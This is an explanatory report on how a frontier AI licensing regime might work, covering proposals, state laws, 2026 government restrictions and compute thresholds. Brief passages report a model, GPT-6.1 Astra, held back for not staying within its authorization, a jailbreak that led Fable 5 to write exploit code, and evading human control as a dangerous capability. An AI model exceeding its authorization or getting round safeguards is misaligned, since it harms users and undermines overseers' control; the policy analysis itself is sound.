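# Which AI developers and states would qualify for a frontier AI license

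## What a frontier AI license is and who the candidates are

A frontier AI license is official permission, required by law or treaty, to develop or release AI models at the edge of current capability. Licensing is stricter than a reporting duty, which lets a developer proceed once it has informed the state. It also applies earlier than liability, under which a court awards damages after harm has happened. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes the basic arrangement, in which developers register with a government body that requires them to follow certain practices while they train and deploy their models.

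Nuclear power is already licensed this way. In the United States, a company with the money and a good site for a reactor still needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, to run one. On the older of the two legal routes, it needs a construction permit before it builds and an operating license before it starts the plant, and getting the permit doesn't guarantee the license. The license sets conditions on safety and physical security. Inspectors check that the company meets them, and the Commission can suspend or revoke the license if it doesn't.

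An AI licensing authority would have poorer tools for assessing applications than a nuclear regulator has. Engineers can check a reactor design against well-understood physics, but the science of testing AI models is, in Smith's judgment, still at an early stage, and most of the people who understand it work in industry or universities.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, gives three reasons for requiring developers to get permission beforehand. New capabilities turn up in models without warning, sometimes only after release. Users can often get round a model's safeguards with prompts called "jailbreaks". And because running a model costs far less than training it, many people who could never have built a model can use it once it is stolen or published. A fine does little about a model that has already spread. The argument is strongest for irreversible harms and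 weaker for the ordinary failures that product law handles tolerably well.

Anderljung and colleagues write only that the right regime "may even include" licensing, and they list whether it would be warranted and feasible yet as an open question. Their text summarizes a longer white paper. Some of that paper's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, which would be among the first companies to apply for a license. Anderljung and colleagues say it is healthy to suspect bias for this reason.

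Governments can also step in without a licensing system. Government directives have forced Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to pull models from its two most powerful lines, Fable and Mythos, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*. Unlike such a directive, which deals with one product after its launch, a license would have set the conditions in advance for every developer.

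### National and multilateral licenses

Most of the American debate has been about a national license. Smith considers the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy and a new federal agency as possible licensing bodies. He warns that overbroad rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies and damage the American position in AI. The second risk is a strong argument against a purely national license, because a foreign competitor may do whatever the licensed firm has to give up.

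A multilateral regime is meant to remove that advantage. Participating states would agree on common rules for who may build the most capable models, and each would apply them to its own firms. Several developers would hold licenses at once and keep competing, so the regime differs from a single international laboratory that does all frontier work for its members.

States would also answer to one another for their firms. If a developer with a national license hid an alarming test result, only its own government would deal with it. Under a multilateral license, the other member states could demand an explanation from that government, ask to inspect, and eventually stop recognizing the licenses it grants. Every developer based in that country would then lose recognition, including those that had hidden nothing.

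Nuclear power is only a partial precedent. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires each member state to run a licensing system and to ban the operation of nuclear plants without a license. The license holder has prime responsibility for safety, and the state must ensure that the holder meets it. But each state sets its own detailed licensing standards, and the Convention relies mostly on meetings where governments question one another's reports. A similar convention for AI would create common duties but fairly weak means of enforcing them.

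As of December 2026, no treaty requires AI developers to hold a frontier AI license, and no international body issues one. Who would qualify depends on rules that states have not yet written.

### Needing a license and deserving one

Any licensing law needs a coverage threshold, above which a developer must have a license, and entry criteria, which an applicant must meet to get one. Four entry criteria recur in the proposals: access to computing power, security of model weights, safety practice, and a home state that complies, meaning the state whose law governs the applicant. A law can set each criterion leniently or strictly.

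Lawmakers can set the coverage threshold in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total used in training measures the size of the effort behind a model. An H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in actual training, so a single chip would need about 8,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Developers therefore use tens of thousands of chips at once, of several makes and generations. Analysts convert these fleets into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing capacity. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two, although the ratio depends on the numerical precision used in the comparison.

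A model is made up of numbers called weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. It is closed if the developer keeps them on its own or its partners' servers and lets customers use the model only through an app or a programming interface.

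If the coverage threshold were 10^26 FLOP, two hypothetical firms could be treated very differently. A large firm uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model and stores the weights on servers that a competent criminal gang could break into. It needs a license but would not get one under any serious security criterion. A small firm uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP, makes good use of methods that its bigger rivals have published, and ends up a few months behind the best model in the world. Because it is below the threshold, it needs no license and does not have to meet the security criterion, however bad its security is.

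Real developers show a similar mismatch between effort and result. In November, Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* gave scores on an index that combines several benchmarks:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 50 |
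| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 34 |

xAI has built some of the largest training sites in the world, yet its Grok 4.7 scores twelve points below the model from Moonshot, a Chinese startup. The article garbles several model names and its list omits newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but a twelve-point gap is harder to dismiss. A threshold in FLOP could well cover xAI and miss Moonshot, even though Moonshot's model is stronger.

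Lawmakers could draw the line by capability instead. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable general models that could have dangerous capabilities, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control, sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security. This definition fits the concern better than a count of operations does, but using it to trigger a license runs into the first problem they identify. If nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, a developer learns that it needed a license only after it has trained the model. A developer can estimate its FLOP before training starts, though a FLOP threshold has the drawback shown by the small firm in the example.

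Computing power thus has two easily confused uses. It can set a coverage threshold, which determines who must apply, and it can serve as an entry criterion, which tests whether an applicant can train a frontier model.

### Licensing a firm, a training run or a release

A frontier AI license can cover a firm, a training run or the release of a model. For a firm license, the authority judges the organization's security, testing and record. A training-run license is granted before training starts and permits one run of a stated size, usually in a stated data center. A release license permits the developer to make a finished model available on stated terms.

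Smith uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how separate licenses could work together. Microsoft, which supplied the hardware for ChatGPT, would hold a license for its data centers. OpenAI would apply for a development license to train a model in one of them, and later for a separate license to deploy it. A legislature could instead require one license covering all three activities, which the developer must obtain at the outset and then keep, or require only a release license and refuse it to any model whose training was unsafe.

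Smith points out a gap in the last option. Thieves can steal a model from a badly protected cluster during training, and refusing to license the release does not recover the weights. Licensing only the firm also leaves a gap, because an authority that approved an organization two years ago knows nothing about the model the organization is training today. A regime aimed at catastrophic misuse probably needs some control over all three.

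According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems in the autumn and resumed after cutting the models off from the internet. It had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not stay within its authorization as well as the company wanted, and in November it released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI made these decisions itself, but under training-run and release licenses, a public authority would have had a say in the restart and the November release.

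These licenses are harder to draft than the three labels suggest, beginning with the license for releases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while Mythos goes to organizations that pass a verification program. One training run produced two releases with very different risks, so a release license has to cover the safeguards and the list of users as well as the weights. Timing is also unclear. Google announced its strongest model in October (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and first gave it to a select group of cybersecurity experts. It made the model generally available on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), and a law would have to specify which of the two dates counts as the release.

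It can also be unclear when a model's training ends. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that in early November Musk said the next xAI model, Grok 4.8, had finished pretraining, the long first phase on very large amounts of data, but was still in reinforcement learning, in which reward signals improve the model's answers. A license that covered only pretraining would leave out a phase that can add a good deal of capability. Models derived from other models raise a similar problem. *Meta 推出基于 Muse Wonder 训练的现有模型专用版本，主动记忆与专注能力下放* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that after launching its Muse Wonder models in October, Meta released specialized versions of its existing models, trained on the basis of Muse Wonder, in its consumer assistants. Whether each derived model needs its own license would determine how much paperwork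 the regime creates and how many models fall outside it.

Even identifying the firm can be hard. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and has since merged it into its own AI unit, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). American law forbids transferring a reactor license without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's consent. An AI license would need a similar rule, or a buyer could get a license by buying the company that holds it.

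### The candidates in December 2026

The table below lists plausible applicants, along with the main developers in some states that might want a seat in a licensing regime but have no developer near the frontier. Being listed does not mean that a developer would qualify.

Autumn reporting identifies a flagship, the most capable model on offer, for six developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects. Anthropic's flagship is the shared model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Google released two lesser Gemini 4 models in November, which left Carbon at the top of the family, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*, a Japanese news summary. The same summary reports that xAI is testing Grok 4.8 with some users, so the table lists Grok 4.7. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and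 Muse Wonder Full* calls the pair the company's most capable models to date. The only source for Moonshot's entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the Hindustan Times list.

The other rows list a model family and whether the developer usually releases its weights. The exact flagship models in December 2026 are unconfirmed for these developers, some of which release new versions every few months.

| Developer | Home state | Flagship or model family | Weights |
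|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | Closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
| xAI (SpaceX) | United States | Grok 4.7; Grok 4.8 in trials | Closed |
| Microsoft | United States | MAI family | Usually closed |
| Amazon | United States | Nova family | Usually closed |
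| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek family | Usually open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen family | Mixed; largest models often closed |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unconfirmed; earlier Kimi models open |
| Z.ai | China | GLM family | Usually open |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao and Seed families | Mostly closed |
| Tencent | China | Hunyuan family | Mixed |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo family | Usually open |
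| Mistral | France | Mistral family | Mixed |
| Cohere | Canada | Command family | Often published, with limits on commercial use |
| LG AI Research | South Korea | Exaone family | Often published, with limits on use |
| SK Telecom | South Korea | A.X family | Usually open |
| Naver | South Korea | HyperCLOVA X family | Mixed |
| Preferred Networks | Japan | PLaMo family | Mixed |
| NTT | Japan | tsuzumi family | Usually closed |
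| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Falcon family | Usually open |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | United Arab Emirates | K2 family | Usually open |
| Sarvam AI | India | Sarvam family | Usually open |

Meta's row would have looked different a few years ago. In January 2024, Smith used Meta's Llama models as his example of weights that anyone can download, but IT之家 reports that the Muse Wonder series is closed. A developer that closes its later models still cannot recall weights it has already published.

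The home-state column leaves out some complications. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company, which would presumably apply for the license, is American. An American developer that rents a data center in the Gulf would train its model on the territory of a second state. If the regime licensed data centers as well as developers, as in Smith's example, that second state would also be responsible for firms of its own.

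## Where the entry criteria come from

No single law or proposal contains all four entry criteria. Nearly every licensing text since 2023 requires some safety practices, and most require security for model weights. The home state matters mainly when several countries try to share one set of rules. Computing power is usually a threshold for whether the rules apply at all, so using it to judge applicants needs some justification.

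### Licensing schemes from 2023 to 2025

In their full 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues treat a license for deployment, and perhaps for development, as one way to enforce safety standards. They list four standards as a minimum. Developers would assess a model's risks by testing for dangerous capabilities and checking whether people can control it. Outside experts would examine the model. A standard protocol would set how the model could be released, based on its assessed risk. Developers would repeat the assessment if important new information turned up later. For frontier models, the paper also mentions a risk assessment before training.

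The safety criterion comes from this list. The four standards don't include protecting the weights, even though the rapid spread of models is one of the paper's three reasons for regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024) makes security a condition of starting to train.

*Certified Safe* proposes approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product, and in some cases may not develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments. The plan borrows from the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft. A developer that plans a training run above a high compute threshold must first obtain a Training Authorization, which covers the model's details, the timetable and the expected growth in capabilities. The regulator also verifies the agreed safety and security measures. During training, the regulator monitors the run and specifies the requirements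 for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. The developer performs the experiments after training ends. If the results satisfy the requirements, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of use and the duties that continue after release.

The immature science of testing AI models weakens the aircraft analogy, as it does the nuclear one. *Certified Safe* itself names five main challenges, which include the lack of a complete list of requirements for a safe model and the lack of reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. A regulator could probably check locks, staff vetting and network access long before it could certify a model's behavior. The security criterion is therefore easier to turn into a pass-or-fail test than the safety criterion, provided the developer allows inspections.

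Both schemes attach their rules mostly to models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues for regulating the large firms that build them instead. Its main example of the model-based approach is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That autumn, OpenAI's o1 models showed that letting a model reason for longer before it answers could greatly improve its performance. The small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, even though it was almost certainly trained with less compute than the bill's threshold.

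They also show how hard it is to count FLOP for legal purposes. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data, whether to count work twice when a developer repeats it after restarting a crashed run from a saved copy, and whether a license should cover a model trained with less compute using a method that a covered model discovered. Two states might well decide these questions differently, and firms would have a reason to count their compute in ways that keep them just under the threshold.

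Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover a firm once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed some amount. They estimate that five to ten American developers are at the frontier. Covering the firm would let a regulator examine practices that testing a finished model can't reveal, such as how the firm guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. Their case against counting FLOP is convincing, but a developer that built a strong model on a small budget could stay below a spending threshold as easily as a compute threshold. They also don't choose between licensing and lighter duties. The entry criteria follow their proposal in treating the applicant as an organization and assessing its security and safety practices.

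### The coverage thresholds that laws already set

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold.

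California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue test. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles, for California, the question of when training ends that came up with Grok 4.8. A "large frontier developer", which has heavier duties, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so while SpaceX owns xAI, xAI cannot avoid the revenue test on the basis of its own sales alone.

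New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's 2025 version relied on $100 million in computing costs, but the amended law uses California's two figures. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) groups Illinois' SB 315 with the New York and California laws as sharing common requirements, but it is unconfirmed whether SB 315's numerical thresholds match theirs.

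In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that federal law cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also have either large AI revenue or a large research budget, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

| Text | Compute line | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | None | Law |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | Law |
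| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | Law, effective January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Same family as the California and New York laws |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $100 million in computing costs for the model | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Anthropic's federal framework | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research | Proposal |

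All of these thresholds determine which developers a law covers. A developer that meets California's threshold must give the public certain documents and reports, and it can face penalties if it doesn't. It doesn't need permission to train, so the state has no license to refuse or revoke. The financial thresholds don't measure merit. A firm with $600 million in revenue is no safer than one with $400 million, though it can better afford the paperwork.

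### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026

The American government has already restricted two developers' models without publishing any entry criteria. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. The company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive gave no details of the security concern.

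The cause seems to have been a jailbreak. TechCentral, a South African technology site, reports that researchers at Amazon got around one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do similar work, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

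Access returned about two weeks later. Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to proactively look for security risks and deal with them, according to a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reported by the German broadcaster DW. Lutnick also announced in a post, which appears in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that "a license is no longer required" to export the models. An export license permits a company to pass something to foreigners. It differs from a frontier AI license, but for those weeks the requirement had much the same effect on Anthropic's release.

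Before the first dispute was over, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, report that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* describes case-by-case approval with unclear criteria. OpenAI used milder language in its announcement, saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government and would release the model more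 widely in the coming weeks.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, had meanwhile served in the White House and contributed to the administration's AI strategy. In late June he argued in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that an executive order signed that month had created a de facto licensing regime. The order described its testing program as voluntary, but the government had now withdrawn one model and restricted another, and, he wrote, "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He meant that officials didn't know either, and he reasoned that without a standard they had no basis for judging a model safe and would refuse every general release. He prefaced the essay with a disclaimer that it was not OpenAI's view, official or unofficial.

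Ball also described the harms of delaying a model's release. A developer recovers much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up. Investors have financed data centers on the assumption that American firms can sell to the whole world. Developers also learn how well safeguards work, and where they block harmless requests, by watching large numbers of people use the model, which they cannot do before its release.

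His forecast of constant refusals soon proved wrong. Fable 5 came back, and both companies have since released successors. The complaint about missing requirements has held up better. According to TechCentral, Anthropic described its negotiation with the government as having no rules, protocol or playbook. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to stop unsafe deployments through a statutory process based on technical facts. A license with stated criteria would be one form of such a process.

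### Who would decide under the 2026 proposals

OpenAI published its federal blueprint on June 2, ten days before the Fable directive. It would require developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. Large developers would also have to pay for an independent audit every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block their release. The developer would make the decision and disclose CAISI's findings and its own response.

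If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Food and Drug Administration once faced similar time pressure. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 drug law gave it only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. A short deadline protects firms from a slow regulator, but it can amount to automatic approval if the regulator is understaffed. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ball, who favors OpenAI's design because mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep the process from becoming a licensing regime. Mowshowitz worries that mild fines, or a government unwilling to enforce the rules, would make the design ineffective.

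Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on July 14 (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He argues that the United States should set up a Standards Body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that supervises brokers under federal oversight. The industry would probably provide most of its funding. A model that reached certain benchmark scores would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab".

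At first these labs would voluntarily hand over models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. That second stage would in effect be a release license. Hassabis also lists practices for the labs themselves, including strong internal cybersecurity and vetting key staff, but these would remain recommendations, so a lab with poor security could apparently still get its model approved.

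The rules could apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed. TechCentral's report points out that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Denying those developers access to the American market would put some pressure on firms that sell there, but it would do little about weights that anyone can already download.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have the power to block AI models, although the details of the proposal have changed over the year. In June he called for an agency, modeled on the FAA, that could block or withdraw a dangerous model. By October the company was showing members of Congress a narrower draft. *Anthropic đề xuất cơ chế đình chỉ các mô hình AI*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, describes a system in which the Commerce Department would ask a federal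 court in Washington to suspend a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and serious enough to cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or gravely injure more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend a model on its own authority, a limit that seems to respond to the June proposal.

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. The fullest account of who would do what is in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), from Japan:

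- Developers would assess risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they begin to use one internally, as well as before general release.
- Government agencies or authorized third parties would test models and audit developers. The authorities could block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to society were unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
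- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- Models at given capability levels would have to meet matching safety and security standards. If they didn't, the authorities could block training or deployment.

These principles would go further than the October draft, since the authorities could intervene in training and would not have to wait for an imminent disaster. Developers still would not need a license, because one that had done its assessments could go ahead unless somebody stopped it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, mentions licensed third parties, but the licenses would be for testers.

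Critics doubt that the principles would be effective. Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that companies could game the risk reports, and points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate safety policy. Representative Greg Casar would find no entry criterion strict enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

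The proposals differ most in what happens if the public body does nothing. Under a true license the developer has to wait.

| Proposal | What the developer must show | Who decides | If the public body does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Verified safety and security before training; passed experiments before release | Regulator | No training and no release |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Safety framework, yearly audit, weight security; submission to a CAISI evaluation | Developer | Release goes ahead after the deadline |
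| Hassabis, voluntary stage | Nothing binding | Developer | Release goes ahead |
| Hassabis, mandatory stage | A pass in the Standards Body's tests | Standards Body, for the American market | No release in the United States |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Risk assessments, outside tests and audits, safeguards that match capability | Developer, unless the authorities block it | Developer goes ahead once it has met its duties |

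### Why capability is not a fifth criterion

A law could also require applicants to prove that their models are good enough. Hassabis's plan seems to come close to this, because a lab earns its title through benchmark scores, but the title determines who has to submit models for review. It is therefore a coverage threshold, though it also carries some prestige.

Capability would be a circular entry criterion for a license to train. An applicant would need a frontier model to get permission to build one, so a newcomer could qualify only by first training one without a license. Dangerous capabilities would also help an applicant qualify, even though developers should face stricter requirements if, for example, their models are very good at finding holes in software.

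Measurement is another obstacle. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their capability-based definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is unclear which properties of a model should worry a regulator, and they expect such properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every quarter. A developer could then lose its qualification because the tests had changed, even if its security and conduct had stayed the same.

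Capability still has two proper uses. It can set the coverage threshold, as in Hassabis's plan, and Anthropic's June framework would eventually use it this way by replacing the FLOP line with capability tests. It can also determine how strict the safety requirements are, as in Amodei's fifth principle.

### The low and the high bar

The table below compares developers and states using illustrative entry criteria based on these laws and proposals. No legislature has adopted these criteria, and none of the proposals contains them in this form. Some of the choices are open to dispute.

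Computing power is the entry criterion with the weakest support. The laws use it to decide who owes duties, and Ball and Ramakrishnan use spending for the same purpose. It belongs among the criteria because a firm that cannot obtain the chips cannot use a license to train at the frontier, and because states increasingly control who can obtain them. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants to stop chip shipments to China and cut off remote access from China to data centers. The low bar of 10^26 FLOP comes from California law. The 90-day limit is an assumption, added because a small cluster could reach almost any total if it ran long enough. The high bar is ten times the low one. A developer that gets strong results from modest hardware can fail either bar.

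For security, the bars use a scale from the research organization RAND, which runs from SL1 to SL5 according to how strong an attacker the protection can withstand. Even the low bar excludes developers that publish the weights of the models they want to license, because they cannot protect published weights from theft. The low bar is stricter on this point than Hassabis's plan, which would allow open models that passed his tests.

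The low safety bar requires an applicant to publish documents of the kind that OpenAI's blueprint and California's law call for. The high bar also holds the applicant to what it has published, by adding the audit OpenAI proposes and a duty to stop, which comes from Amodei's fifth principle.

The low bar for the home state follows laws such as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The high bar combines the blocking power in Amodei's principles with outside verification. The idea of outside verification comes from two international schemes, the proposed Secure Chips Agreement and jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies states instead of firms.

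Each verdict on these criteria is "pass", "fail" or "cannot be told from public evidence", and reflects the situation in December 2026.

| Entry criterion | Low bar | High bar | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to computing power | Able to train with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on owned or rented chips | 10^27 FLOP in 90 days | California SB 53 for the 10^26 figure; Ball and Ramakrishnan for assessing the firm |
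| Security of model weights | Weights unpublished and a published security program aimed at RAND level SL3 | SL4 or above, confirmed by an outsider | *Certified Safe*; OpenAI; RAND's scale for the levels |
| Safety practice | A published safety framework and published dangerous-capability results for the current flagship | Also an independent audit and a binding duty to stop at stated limits | Anderljung and colleagues and OpenAI for testing, publication and audit; Amodei for the duty to stop |
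| A home state that complies | A binding law in force at the developer's seat that lets a public body demand safety information | A national authority able to block training or release, in a state that accepts outside verification | SB 53 and the EU AI Act for the low bar; Amodei, jurisdictional certification and the Secure Chips Agreement for the high bar |

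## Access to computing power

A company can own AI chips, rent them out or use them to train a frontier model, and few companies do all three. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, owns hundreds of thousands and rents them out. Google owns more than anyone else, but its cloud customers, search engine and advertising business use many of them. If a regulator counted only the chips each company owns, CoreWeave would pass the compute test and OpenAI would fail it.

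The compute thresholds apply equally to owned and rented chips. A developer's total includes the chips that it has in service or under contract and could use in one training run. Each chip counts only toward the total of whoever decides what runs on it, so that it isn't counted for both its owner and its renter.

### How many chips the bars require

One formula links a fleet of chips to the size of model it can train:

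training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

A chip's peak speed is the speed listed on its data sheet, and utilization is the fraction of that speed that a training run achieves. Utilization is well below one because chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and because large runs crash and restart. An H100's peak is about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. The calculation assumes 40 percent utilization over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

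One H100 then performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching the low bar of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 32,000 chips, and reaching the high bar of 10^27 takes roughly 320,000.

These thresholds are approximate. At 30 percent utilization, they rise to 43,000 and 430,000 chips. On the other hand, a developer whose model tolerated 8-bit training might need only half as many chips. The H100's peak in 8-bit arithmetic is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a methods paper from a research organization that tracks the world's AI chips. Epoch AI also uses 8-bit peaks to convert other chips into H100-equivalents, so its totals are similarly uncertain. Still, the largest applicants exceed the lower threshold by far more than a factor of two.

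Under the formula, a low-bar run uses about 69 million chip-hours. That would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour, a rate that Epoch AI uses for H100s, or $180 million after the 30 percent rise in rental prices this year. A high-bar run would cost ten times as much. Even a low-bar run would be a very large expense for a startup. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion, so both could afford a high-bar run.

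A developer also needs chips for more than the final training run. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research. A firm with exactly 32,000 chips could meet the low threshold only by stopping its other computing work for three months.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates chip ownership from sales. Epoch AI first works out how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, mainly from the sellers' revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. Nvidia, for example, tells investors that roughly half of its data-center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Outside analysts estimate each company's share, and Epoch AI checks the result against what those companies spend on equipment. It runs the calculation many times with different values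 for the uncertain inputs, then reports the median and a 90 percent confidence interval.

Epoch AI calculates that, at the end of 2025, five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the AI computing power it tracks, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total. Its lead comes from the TPU, a chip it designs itself, which provides almost 4 million (range 3.1 to 4.5 million) of its 5 million H100-equivalents.

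The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but not all of them were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number running at 16 million if chips take one quarter to install and 12 million if they take two. In April, Epoch AI (2026) also corrected its ownership data, because an error in how it subtracted Oracle's chips had inflated the world total by about a million. A firm's share could easily be off by a percentage point or two.

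### Who uses them

A second Epoch AI dataset covers the computing power that five developers use for research, training and serving their products. The table gives the December 2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column divides the high bar of 320,000 chips by each median estimate.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range | Part of the fleet needed for the high bar |
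|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 20% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 27% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 32% |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 52% |

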